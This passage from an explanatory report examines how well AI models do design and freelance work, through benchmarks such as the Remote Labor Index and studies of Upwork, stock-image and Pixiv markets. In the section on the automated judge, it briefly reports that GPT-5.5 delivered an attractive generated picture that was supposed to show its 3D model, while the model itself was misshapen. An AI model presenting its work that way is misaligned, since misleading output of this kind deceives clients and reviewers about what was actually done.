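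Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) has the most direct comparison with professionals. The test uses 33 real briefs from clients of Contra's freelance marketplace, and the examples on display are mostly websites. For each brief, 68 professional designers compared pairs of designs without knowing who or what had made them, casting 4,311 votes in total.

| Entry | Comparisons won | Rating |
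|---|---|---|
| Gestalt | 90% | 1,931 |
| Human designer | 74% | 1,739 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73% | 1,713 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70% | 1,668 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1,638 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 36% | 1,366 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12% | 1,121 |

If the ratings use the usual scale, voters would prefer the professional's design to Fable 5.2's about 54% of the time, and the margins of error overlap. On that scale, they would prefer Gestalt's design to the professional's about 75% of the time. The leaderboard describes Gestalt only as "stealth" and doesn't name its maker, so outsiders can't tell what kind of system it is.

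The margins of error account for chance variation in the votes (about 500 per entry), but probably not for the choice of briefs. There were only 33 briefs, with one professional design for each, so other briefs or other designers could easily reverse the small gap between the professional designs and Fable 5.2's. Even so, professional designers who couldn't see who had made each design rated the best AI-made ones about as highly as those of their peers.

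AI-made sites may also look alike, as the AI flyers of 2026 did. Pipeline Mag's *AI Models Beat Humans on the Design Brief* (2026) reports on Design Creativity Bench, a test in which all 15 models met more than 90% of the criteria in each brief. Their designs resembled one another more than they resembled human work. The article is AI-generated, so its details are less reliable than the paper's. If it is right, a client who checks a design only against the brief won't notice that it looks like a competitor's.

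### What a finished-looking site can lack

A website can win a comparison of designs and still fail its users. One common fault is poor accessibility, which means that people with disabilities can't use the page. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, require a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. The ratio is

(L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05)

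where L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose the bakery's site has white text on a bright orange button with a brightness of 0.40. The ratio is 1.05 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.3, so the button fails.

Some tests of AI designs would miss this. Liu and colleagues score readability by how cluttered the background behind the text is, and a plain orange button has no clutter. Software can measure contrast, so an agent could easily add that check. It is harder to test whether a blind customer using a screen reader, a program that reads pages aloud, can order a birthday cake.

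Designers do user research to learn what people need, either by asking them or by watching them use a prototype. A bakery's customers, for example, may want allergen information before anything else, which the owner might not think to put in a prompt. An agent can make a new prototype quickly, but somebody still has to find the customers and watch them use it. The Contra test doesn't measure this work because it starts from a finished brief.

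The site also has to work. An order form can look complete even if no order ever reaches the bakery. Receiving orders takes a database, a payment service and a computer to run them on. Coding agents can also write much of the code for this, but the owner would still have to choose a payment company, keep customers' details safe and deal with missing orders.

A website is easier to keep consistent than a set of generated pictures, because every page can use the same CSS file for its colours and typefaces. An agent can still give two pages different menus or illustrate them in different styles.

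### The Remote Labor Index

Completing a whole paid job is a harder test for these tools than producing a single design. In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 freelance projects in fields including graphic design, video, architecture, 3D modelling, audio and web apps. Most of the projects came from experienced Upwork freelancers, who sold the researchers examples of past work for an average of $41 each (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each project has a brief, any files the freelancer started from and the finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

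An AI agent receives the brief and files and must deliver the finished job. Three people compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

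The judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project and agreed 94.4% of the time. Almost every project failed, so two judges who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

The table uses the automation rates in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025), a leaderboard that Scale has since updated. The project counts are calculated from those rates.

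| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, the best in July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some reports, including the July newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges had scored only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects is 35 passes, so the final figure implies three more among the remaining 22. Because the test covered only 240 projects, Fable 5's success rate on similar work could be about 12% to 21%, but even the bottom of that range is well above the 2.5% of 2025.

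Better models account for only part of the rise, because the researchers also gave the newer models more help. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agents in the latest tests could operate more than 30 professional programs and work on a project for up to 24 hours. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The spending limit rose from $30 a project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. The 15.8% therefore doesn't show how much the models alone improved, though a client would care only about the result.

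Fable 5 might not have been cheaper than a freelancer. If every attempt had cost the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the $632.60 that a professional's work cost on average. Many attempts probably cost less, and a client could avoid the kinds of project that usually fail. The agents of 2025 also tended to succeed on cheaper jobs. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each.

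The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the hours a professional needed for a job increased, so an illustrator can't assume a project is safe from automation just because it takes a week. AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly.

### Graphic design within the index

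The leaderboard gives one automation rate for all types of work, so the rate for graphic design alone could be much higher. For example, if 24 of the 240 projects were graphic design and Fable 5 passed half of them, it would have passed only 26 of the other 216, or 12%, given its total of 38.

Simple graphics seem to have done better than average in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues report that the successful projects were mostly creative, especially audio and image work, including advertisements and logos. Scale AI's summary at the time was that agents succeeded at making something new from a simple prompt and failed at complex editing or at following a precise brief. In one project, the client supplied a picture of a ring and wanted a different cut of diamond. The agent ignored the picture and delivered two new images, each of a different ring.

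About 46% of the work in 2025 was poor quality, 36% was incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files and 15% was inconsistent, with some work in more than one category. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next, or made childlike drawings out of basic shapes. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes this basic, but a job can still fail on one detail. Fable 5's version of a similar ring project was much better than earlier attempts, but its 3D model still looked unprofessional up close. The Center for AI Safety shows three Fable 5 projects, including an advertising video, and says a client would not accept any of them as finished.

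### Why an automated judge accepted too much

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. This agent opened and inspected the professional's work and the AI's, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its strictness using four older models, so that it accepted about 3% of their work, as human judges had. They then tested it on two other models.

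| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, that means the AI judge accepted about 43 projects instead of 15. At least 28 of those 43 acceptances were therefore mistakes, so a client who relied on the judge would have paid for unusable work about two times out of three.

Checking the work properly means opening each file in the right professional program and inspecting it, which is where AI agents are weakest. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D file to discover that the model itself was misshapen and had no surface textures. A flyer can have a similar hidden fault, such as text that looks right but is part of the background picture.

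The judge's strictness was also set using output from models whose failures were mostly obvious. Newer models can produce work that looks better but is still unusable, so the same threshold may be too lenient for them.

The AI judge still ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. Contra Labs reports a similar correlation of 0.94 between its checklist scores and designers' ratings of the models. Correlations this high support using the scores to compare models, but the AI judge's errors show that a high correlation can't establish whether the better model is good enough to pay for.

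### Newer models and ordinary clients

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both released since July, do not seem to have index scores yet. They will probably score higher than earlier models, because operating software was one of the main weaknesses and has improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a smaller test of six newer models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average across all the tasks. On every task, the models' work fell short of what Epoch would accept from an employee without revision. Given many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a graphic, while a staff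 designer produced a clean, simple chart. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that those later models didn't meet the standard either.

The Contra results look much better for AI partly because voters only chose which of two designs they preferred, while Epoch's graders judged whether the work was ready to use. Epoch also left basic chart-making out of the test because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably in one try. Epoch has partly automated that task.

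The Remote Labor Index makes the work easier for an AI by giving it clearer briefs than real clients often provide. The freelancers who had done the jobs supplied the briefs, and the researchers checked that each contained everything needed to finish the work. The index also leaves out back-end development, the hidden part of a website that handles orders and payments, and projects that require contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

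In another respect, the index sets a higher standard than clients who need only adequate work. A bakery owner might accept an almost free AI flyer that the judges would reject, and a designer would then lose the commission.

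## What happened to freelance design work on online platforms

Freelance platforms record the jobs clients post and the contracts they award, so economists can use this data to check illustrators' reports of lost work. Two early studies found that freelance designers lost work after image models spread in 2022, but one put the loss at about 2% of jobs and the other at 18.5% of job posts. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted and whom they used for comparison. Newer studies extend into 2026 but don't isolate the effect of image models on design.

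### Jobs per freelancer on Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, used the work histories of about 81,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. OpenAI released the image model DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Midjourney followed in July. The study compared freelancers who offered design, image editing or art with those whose work these models could hardly do. Their Brookings summary, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, gives administrative services, video editing and data entry as examples of such work.

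After April 2022, the image freelancers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1% relative to the comparison group, and their monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. The losses were still growing when the data ended.

The 2.1% probably understates the fall in jobs. Freelancers in the sample started a job only once every two or three months on average, so most months had none. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used a similar function, the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is 0 for no jobs and 0.88 for one job. A drop of 0.021 on that scale means the average freelancer lost at least 0.021 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.024, jobs a month. If that freelancer used to start a job every two or three months, the fall is roughly 5% to 7%. Writers' jobs also fell by only 2% on this scale after the release of ChatGPT, while their chance of getting any job in a given month fell by about 10%.

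Hui and colleagues found that no sign of quality they tested, including past earnings, client ratings, hourly rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, clearly reduced freelancers' losses. Image freelancers who had earned more in the past lost more work. If the researchers measured past earnings on a logarithmic scale, as their wording implies, a designer who had earned twice as much as another lost about 0.8% more jobs and 2.3% more income. Many of the other differences were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

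One possible reason is that weaker freelancers gained more from the new tools. Another is that the best freelancers kept charging high prices after a cheap substitute arrived. But on another crowdsourcing platform, weaker designers seem to have left while more capable ones moved to more complex tasks, according to a 2023 study by Lysyakov and Viswanathan cited in *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025).

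Hui and colleagues had at most four months of data from before April 2022, a short period for checking that the two groups had been following the same trend. Their data also leaves out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023, so the losses could be larger than they found.

### Design posts on another platform

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) used job posts to measure client demand and found that posts for image-related work fell by 17% after image models came out. A 2024 draft of the paper gives separate figures of 18.5% for graphic design and 15.6% for 3D modelling. The data cover about 1.2 million fixed-price posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform. The researchers compared design with jobs they call manual-intensive, which are data entry, audio services and video services.

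The draft's summary figures are enough to reproduce the graphic design estimate roughly. They are averages of the logarithm of weekly posts per country.

| Type of post | Before late July 2022 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 3.05 | 2.69 | −0.36 |
| Data entry | 2.13 | 1.88 | −0.25 |
| Video services | 1.31 | 1.17 | −0.14 |
| Audio services | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.07 |

The three comparison types fell by 0.153 on average. Subtracting that from the fall in graphic design leaves 0.207, which converts to a fall of 18.7%, close to the published 18.5%. The estimate depends heavily on which type is used for comparison. Graphic design fell by 10% relative to data entry alone and by 25% relative to audio services alone.

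The 18.5% estimate also depends on how the researchers weighted countries. Each of the 61 countries counts equally, whether its clients post two design jobs a week or hundreds. Across all posts in the sample, graphic design's share rose from 22.2% to 24.3%, because other kinds of work, such as writing, shrank faster. The combined share of the three comparison types rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. If every post counts equally, graphic design fell only about 1% relative to the comparison group. The 18.5% figure is reasonable for the fall in demand in an average country, but the loss across the whole platform may have been much smaller.

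The timing also suggests that something other than image models may have caused part of the fall. When Demirci and colleagues repeated the analysis with data that stopped before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, graphic design posts had already fallen by 15%. That is a lot to attribute to models that were only a few months old, although some clients may have been experimenting with them. In support of their estimate, the researchers found no difference in trends before July 2022, and the effect disappeared when they tested false release dates for the models. Other statistical methods gave falls of 12% to 17%. But the graphic design estimate compares only four types of job, which is too few to rule out an unrelated change in one of them.

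The same study estimated that ChatGPT reduced posts for software, app and website development by 20.6% relative to manual-intensive jobs in the eight months after its release. This is evidence about coding more than web design, because the category combines website builders with other programmers.

### Why the two estimates differ

On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, clients awarded as few as 25% of the jobs they posted. Suppose clients post 1,000 design jobs and hire somebody for 250, and then image models reduce the number of posts by 185. Designers lose about 46 contracts if the missing posts would have led to hires at the same rate, but none if they all came from people who were only testing the market. Hui and colleagues counted work that freelancers got, so posts that never led to a hire can't affect their result.

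Counting jobs per freelancer can understate the loss of work when freelancers leave a platform. Suppose 100 designers share 100 jobs a month, then the number of jobs falls to 82 and 15 designers close their accounts. The remaining 85 have 0.96 jobs each, so a study of their profiles would show a fall of less than 4%, although the total number of jobs fell by 18%.

Demirci and colleagues give this as a reason for counting job posts, which show what clients asked for regardless of what freelancers did. Posts are the better measure of how much work is available to a designer, as long as clients still hire for the same share of posts.

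The comparison groups also differ. Demirci and colleagues used three kinds of manual-intensive work, while Hui and colleagues used many occupations. A shift in data entry or video therefore has more effect on Demirci and colleagues' estimate, the larger of the two. The studies also cover different platforms, which may attract different clients.

Both studies describe competition from the limited models of 2022. Newer models could plausibly have displaced more work, but these estimates can't be scaled up to show how much.

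### Which skills lost and gained

Teutloff and colleagues studied the effects of ChatGPT in finer detail, using more than three million posts from January 2021 to September 2023. They sorted the posts into 116 groups of similar skills and classified each group by what a language model could do with those skills in November 2022.

| Category | Meaning | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutable | A non-expert with a language model can do the job about as well as an expert | 12 |
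| Complementary | A non-expert can't do it well, but an expert with a language model needs at most half the time | 59 |
| Unaffected | A language model saves even an expert less than half the time | 45 |

Posts for substitutable skills fell by about 25% relative to the unaffected groups. The drop was 59% for writing "About Us" pages, 52% for writing for estate agents, and 23% for translation between Western European languages. Posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled, and machine learning posts grew by 24%. The losses were concentrated in jobs of up to three weeks, which would include most flyers.

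The researchers classed graphic design, Photoshop work and illustration as unaffected because the ChatGPT of November 2022 couldn't make pictures. Posts in the average unaffected group rose by about 17% after ChatGPT's release, but the researchers used these groups as the baseline for other kinds of work and didn't test the effect of image models on them, so the rise doesn't show that designers were safe. The choice probably had little effect on their other estimates. If five of the 45 unaffected groups were design skills and each had lost 18.5% of its posts to image models, the baseline average would have been only about 2% too low.

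Web design is in the complementary category, which as a whole showed no significant change, although heise online's *Artificial intelligence creates jobs for freelancers* reports that the researchers found falling demand in web design and development. Within the complementary category, posts open to novices fell by about 15% relative to comparable posts in the unaffected groups.

The classification is also out of date for web design. In 2022, a bakery owner using ChatGPT still needed someone to turn its code into a website. Design agents can now build the site from a prompt, so at least the simplest web design jobs may now belong in the substitutable category.

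### Price, reputation and the freelancers of 2026

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers across 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026 to find out whether clients now care less about who does the work and more about what it costs.

They built a model that predicts how many contracts a freelancer will get in a quarter from four kinds of information: the freelancer's description of their skills, their education and past employment, their reputation on Upwork, and their hourly rate. They then used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much each one contributed to each prediction.

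Suppose a model predicts four contracts for a designer when it has no information about them, seven with only their reputation, five with only their price, and nine with both. Adding reputation raises the prediction by three contracts if it comes before price and by four if it comes after, so its credit is the average, 3.5. Adding price raises the prediction by one or two, so its credit is 1.5. The two credits add up to the difference between four and nine. With four kinds of information, the researchers needed 16 versions of the model to cover every combination.

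After ChatGPT came out, the combined credit for skills, background and reputation fell by 7.8% in the categories most exposed to AI, compared with unexposed ones, while the credit for price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of data, the fall reached 10.1% and the rise reached 1.8%.

Siddiq and Zhang took their exposure scores from earlier research. Each score is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model alone could help someone do in half the time or less, at the same quality. The scores leave out image models. The table applies their estimates to some of Upwork's categories, using their assumption that the effect rises linearly with exposure.

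| Category | Exposure score | Implied fall in contracts, last year of data |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic design, logos, presentations | 0 | 0% |
| Art and illustration | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Web development | 0.308 | 3.8% |
| Web and mobile design | 0.367 | 4.5% |
| Translation | 0.8 | 9.6% |

The zero for graphic design is an assumption of the method. The researchers put designers at the unexposed end of their scale and measured everyone else against them, so the estimates can't show whether graphic designers lost work. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* nevertheless says that logo and graphic design jobs "seem safe". If image models did take work from designers, the baseline fell too, and the true losses in exposed categories would be larger than the estimates.

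The credit that the model assigns to a profile is also hard to interpret, because a translator's profile identifies the person's occupation as well as describing their skill. When clients stop hiring translators, the model predicts fewer contracts for anyone with such a profile, and the credit for the profile falls. This would happen even if clients still chose the best translator for every remaining job. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the four credits must fall overall when demand falls. The rise in the credit for price is harder to explain by falling demand.

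The researchers therefore ran more direct tests. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong profiles got more contracts than those with weak ones. That gap narrowed by 6.2% more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones, and by 10.3% more in the last year of data. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, by 7.9% in the last year. But when the researchers randomly shuffled the exposure scores among 102 job categories, 17% of the shuffles produced at least as large a change in the profile gap, and 12% produced at least as large a shift towards cheaper freelancers. Only 0.5% produced both, so the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

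Siddiq and Zhang's sample also leaves out newcomers and people who gave up, because it includes only those who had a contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026. It ends a month before OpenAI released Images 2.0. If image models do for design what language models did for writing, clients might start choosing the cheapest designer whose work looks adequate. Hui and colleagues' weak evidence that successful designers lost more work would fit that, but Siddiq and Zhang's data are not enough to infer it.

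### What clients asked for in 2026

Chin and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, compared about 37,000 ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026 with the jobs that clients posted on Upwork. The table shows the design categories and video. The last column gives the percentage change in each category's share of Upwork posts from a year earlier.

| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
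|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.30% | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% |
| Art and illustration | 5.91% | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% |
| Web and mobile design | 0.15% | 5.16% | −0.68 | −12% |
| Video and animation | 1.02% | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |

Graphic design kept almost all of its share on Upwork, while illustration and web design each lost more than a tenth of theirs. The decline in illustration is consistent with displacement by ChatGPT, since people ask it for pictures far more often than clients ask Upwork freelancers for them. But the ChatGPT sample comes from personal accounts and includes private use, so many of those pictures probably didn't replace a commission.

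Web design doesn't fit the displacement pattern, in which heavy ChatGPT use goes with a falling share of posts and light use with a rising share. People rarely use ChatGPT for web design, yet it lost share. Clients may be using other tools, such as Figma Make or coding agents, which don't appear in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. Of the 63 categories matched between 2023 and 2025, 43 followed the pattern. If ChatGPT use and share of posts were unrelated, about half would have.

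These figures are shares of the total, so they can't show how many jobs disappeared. The report gives no total, but it says that content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of all posts over two years, so the total must have fallen too. If it dropped by 10% in the year to the first half of 2026, for example, graphic design posts would have fallen by 11%, and illustration and web design posts by about 20%, while video posts would have risen by 4%. The period includes less than three months after the release of Images 2.0, so these figures are weak evidence of the latest image models' effect.

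### Larger budgets for AI-related projects

In the report, fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects in the same category and month. A project counts as AI-related if the client asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or wants somebody to improve AI output. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher after the same adjustment, but freelancers on hourly AI-related contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients therefore seem to be buying bigger projects while paying about the same hourly rate.

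The total value of paid design work can fall even when the average job budget rises. Suppose clients used to post 100 design jobs at $200 each, worth $20,000. A year later, they post 60 ordinary jobs at $200 and 15 AI-related ones at $304, which is 52% more per job. The average budget has risen by 10%, but the total has fallen by 17%, to $16,560.

Demirci and colleagues found a similar pattern. After ChatGPT came out, clients' maximum budgets for writing and coding jobs rose by about 6% relative to manual-intensive jobs, but the number of posts fell by 21%. Together, those figures imply that the money on offer fell by about 16%. This is a rough estimate because the budget figure comes only from clients who posted both before and after the release. Bids per post rose by about 9%, so freelancers also had more competition for the remaining jobs.

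The 52% is an average over all kinds of work, and Chin and colleagues don't give a separate figure for design. They compare different projects at the same time, so they can't tell what clients would have spent without AI. They acknowledge that the comparison is descriptive and doesn't show that AI caused the larger budgets.

OpenAI sells ChatGPT and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, so both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates new freelance work. Upwork is also an OpenAI customer, and OpenAI's *Upwork puts AI to work, uniting team members, operations and product development* describes it as an "OpenAI shop". Upwork says in its marketing, *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace*, that freelancers who do AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour and that displacement is "limited and transitional". The 40% figure isn't comparable with the 1.5% gap in posted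 rates, because it measures earnings and seems to mix well-paid programming with lower-paid work. Their joint report makes more cautious claims than the marketing and includes evidence that some categories are shrinking.

According to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*, Upwork cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million. The new forecast assumes faster automation by AI and no improvement in the job market. Upwork also blames changes to Google's search engine, which now sends it fewer new clients. This affects the studies too, because fewer new clients means fewer job posts, regardless of what AI can do.

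### How far platforms speak for agencies and employees

Clients can stop using a freelancer at short notice, while an employer has to dismiss somebody or leave a vacancy unfilled. The effects of AI therefore probably appear on platforms earlier than in employment statistics. Platform jobs are also easier to replace, because a client on Upwork usually wants one finished item, while an employed designer does a whole range of tasks. For this reason, Hui and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to ordinary employment.

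A job that disappears from a platform may still go to a person. For example, an agency that used to send its overflow of banner advertisements to a freelancer may now have an employee make them with an image model. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that this could explain why clients posted fewer jobs for novices, since beginners already on the payroll can do more with AI. If so, platform figures overstate the loss of work across the whole trade.

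Platform data could also understate the loss of work, since platforms don't record the commissions that illustrators get through agents. Hui and colleagues cite research finding that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes for each other, so steady hiring on a platform wouldn't show that clients elsewhere were still buying.

Freelance losses could also have only a limited effect on designers as a whole, because only 19% of American graphic designers were self-employed in 2021. If the 18.5% fall in graphic design posts applied to the work of all self-employed graphic designers, and employees lost nothing, the occupation would have lost about 3.5% of its work. Craft and fine artists, 57% of whom are self-employed, would lose about 10.5% under the same assumptions.

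## What happened in markets for ready-made images

Illustrators and photographers also sell pictures that no client commissioned. They upload them to a stock library or an art-sharing site and earn money if someone licenses a picture or pays to see more. Economists have measured how much AI-made pictures crowd out this work on a large stock marketplace and on the biggest site for anime-style art. They have also studied a market for commissioned drawings, where prices could fall.

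### A stock library opens to AI images

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image marketplaces, which offers almost half a billion pictures and videos. Its customers include bloggers and businesses that need a picture for a pamphlet. They pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and the artist receives 33% of the price per image. On a $30 plan with ten images, the artist earns about $1 each time a customer uses a picture.

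In December 2022, the marketplace announced that it would accept AI-made images, and it began accepting them six months later. Artists had to label them, and those who lied risked losing their accounts. Because of copyright worries, the marketplace barred AI images that showed real brands or illustrated the news. These exclusions gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group. They collected about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists and sorted them into 1,841 small markets, each built around a search term. AI images could enter the market for "tennis ball" but not the 395 brand-name markets, such as Starbucks and Tesla.

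In May 2026, Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, presented revised estimates. The table compares them with those of a year earlier.

| Effect of admitting AI images | May 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images uploaded | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists not using AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
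| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 column converts the paper's results from a logarithmic scale. A result of 0.786 for uploads means e^0.786, or 2.19, times as many images, a rise of 119%. The paper's introduction presents some of the logarithmic results as percentages, so its figures of 78% for uploads and 39% for sales are too low. Stanford's article about the study, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), repeats both figures.

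Every effect has the same direction in both versions, but the revised estimates show more market expansion, slightly less crowd-out of sales, and more artists leaving.

By the 2026 estimates, one of these markets that used to sell 100 pictures a month would now sell 182, of which 72 would be made without AI and 110 with it. Sales of pictures made without AI would have fallen by 28, so about a quarter of the 110 AI sales would have replaced one of them and the rest would be extra. This calculation is rough because the estimates are averages across markets of very different sizes.

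The share also depends on when the sales happened. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when, so they assumed that any sale happened in the month the artist uploaded it. As a check in the 2025 paper, they spread the sales over the following months instead. Sales of images made without AI still fell by about a third, but total sales rose by only 13%, which implies that about 70% of AI sales replaced a human-made picture, compared with 40% in the main 2025 estimates. The evidence that AI images displaced human-made ones is therefore much firmer than the evidence on how much the market grew.

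Sales by artists working without AI fell by almost the same percentage as the number of those artists, so average sales per remaining artist barely changed. Goldberg and Lam believe that mostly weaker artists left. If so, the average should have risen. It didn't, which suggests that the artists who stayed were selling less than before, even though they were each uploading about 20% more images.

The comparison with brand-name markets has two weaknesses. Before AI images arrived, customers bought 82% of new pictures in the brand-name markets and only 24% in the others, so the two groups were quite different, although their trends had been similar. Artists can also move between them. A photographer who switched from tennis balls to Starbucks cups would raise output in the comparison group and make the fall in the other markets look larger than it was. One who worked in both and quit altogether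 would lower output in the comparison group and make the fall look smaller.

Artists also started to leave before AI images arrived. Uploads made without AI fell by about 14% in the six months between the announcement and the first AI images. Some artists may have left because they expected the market to get worse, or because buyers were already trying image models elsewhere.

### Moving into niches

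In Goldberg's 2026 estimates, AI images cluster heavily around similar content, which limits their value to buyers. Artists working without AI responded by making more specialised pictures. The researchers measured similarity with a program that turns each picture into a list of about 1,000 numbers. Similar pictures get similar lists, so the researchers could compare pictures by the distances between their lists. Their 2025 paper placed more emphasis on the variety that AI added.

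A photographer might, for example, stop uploading photos of plain croissants on white plates, which an image model can produce by the hundred, and instead photograph the inside of a particular kind of bakery. This could help as long as few AI users think of the same subject.

In the 2025 estimates, the number of images rose by 163% in small markets (search terms with fewer than 374 images beforehand) and by 85% in larger ones. Sales of images made without AI fell less in the small markets, by 23% compared with 38%, but an individual human-made image's chance of selling fell more there, by about seven percentage points compared with four.

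A stock picture of a recognisable person needs that person's signed permission. This rule may have protected some artists, because an AI-made face may resemble somebody real. In markets that mostly consist of pictures of people, output made without AI fell by 17%, compared with 23% elsewhere. Sales fell by about a third in both, so the rule seems to have limited the fall in artists' output but not in their sales.

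### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv, the world's largest site for anime- and manga-style art. Most pictures there are free to view, and artists try to earn money from subscriptions, printed books and commissions. On 3 October 2022, the American company Anlatan added an image generator specialising in anime and manga styles to its NovelAI writing service, for as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22% of the illustrations posted on Pixiv were AI-made, compared with 4% of the comics.

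The researchers used comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators. They followed about 735,000 people who had posted before the launch, up to March 2023. Illustrators' monthly uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. Fewer than 0.5% of these established artists used AI for most of their later posts. Newcomers posted most of the AI images, and those who worked mainly with AI uploaded about 15 illustrations a month, compared with an average of 1.6 for established illustrators.

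The fall was larger among the busiest illustrators. Uploads by the top 1% dropped by about 15%, while uploads by the less active half rose by 7%. The researchers suggest that beginners may have used AI for sketches or details. They also say earlier studies of prominent artists, which found falls of 21% to 38%, may exaggerate the effect on artists in general.

Uploads by commercial illustrators, those who mostly link their posts to sites where they sell something, fell by 14.3% relative to commercial comic artists, while uploads by other illustrators fell by 9.4% relative to other comic artists. Commercial comic artists posted about 12% more after the launch, relative to other comic artists, which makes the drop among commercial illustrators look larger. Measured against non-commercial comic artists, commercial illustrators' uploads fell by only about 4%. The study is therefore weak evidence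 that people who earn money from their art lost more than hobbyists did.

Uploads are also an imperfect measure of income. An illustrator who posts less may be busy with paid requests, or may be keeping pictures away from companies that train AI on them. The researchers had no income data, but they could see when viewers bookmarked each picture, which saves it to the viewer's collection. Bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30% relative to comics. An illustrator who attracts fewer viewers probably finds it harder to sell subscriptions later.

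#### The test by character franchise

Illustrators might also have posted less out of anger or fear about AI. If so, they should have reacted similarly whether they drew Pokémon or characters from another franchise. If competition was the cause, they should have cut back more in the franchises that attracted the most AI images.

Kim and colleagues tested this with 56 franchises, plus original characters. For each one, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations posted by newcomers after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. A result of 0.5 means newcomers posted 50 AI images a month for every 100 illustrations posted monthly before the launch. The video game Genshin Impact had the highest figure, while Jujutsu Kaisen and Detective Conan were close to zero. Franchises differ partly because some owners enforce their copyright more strictly and some characters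 have specialised AI models.

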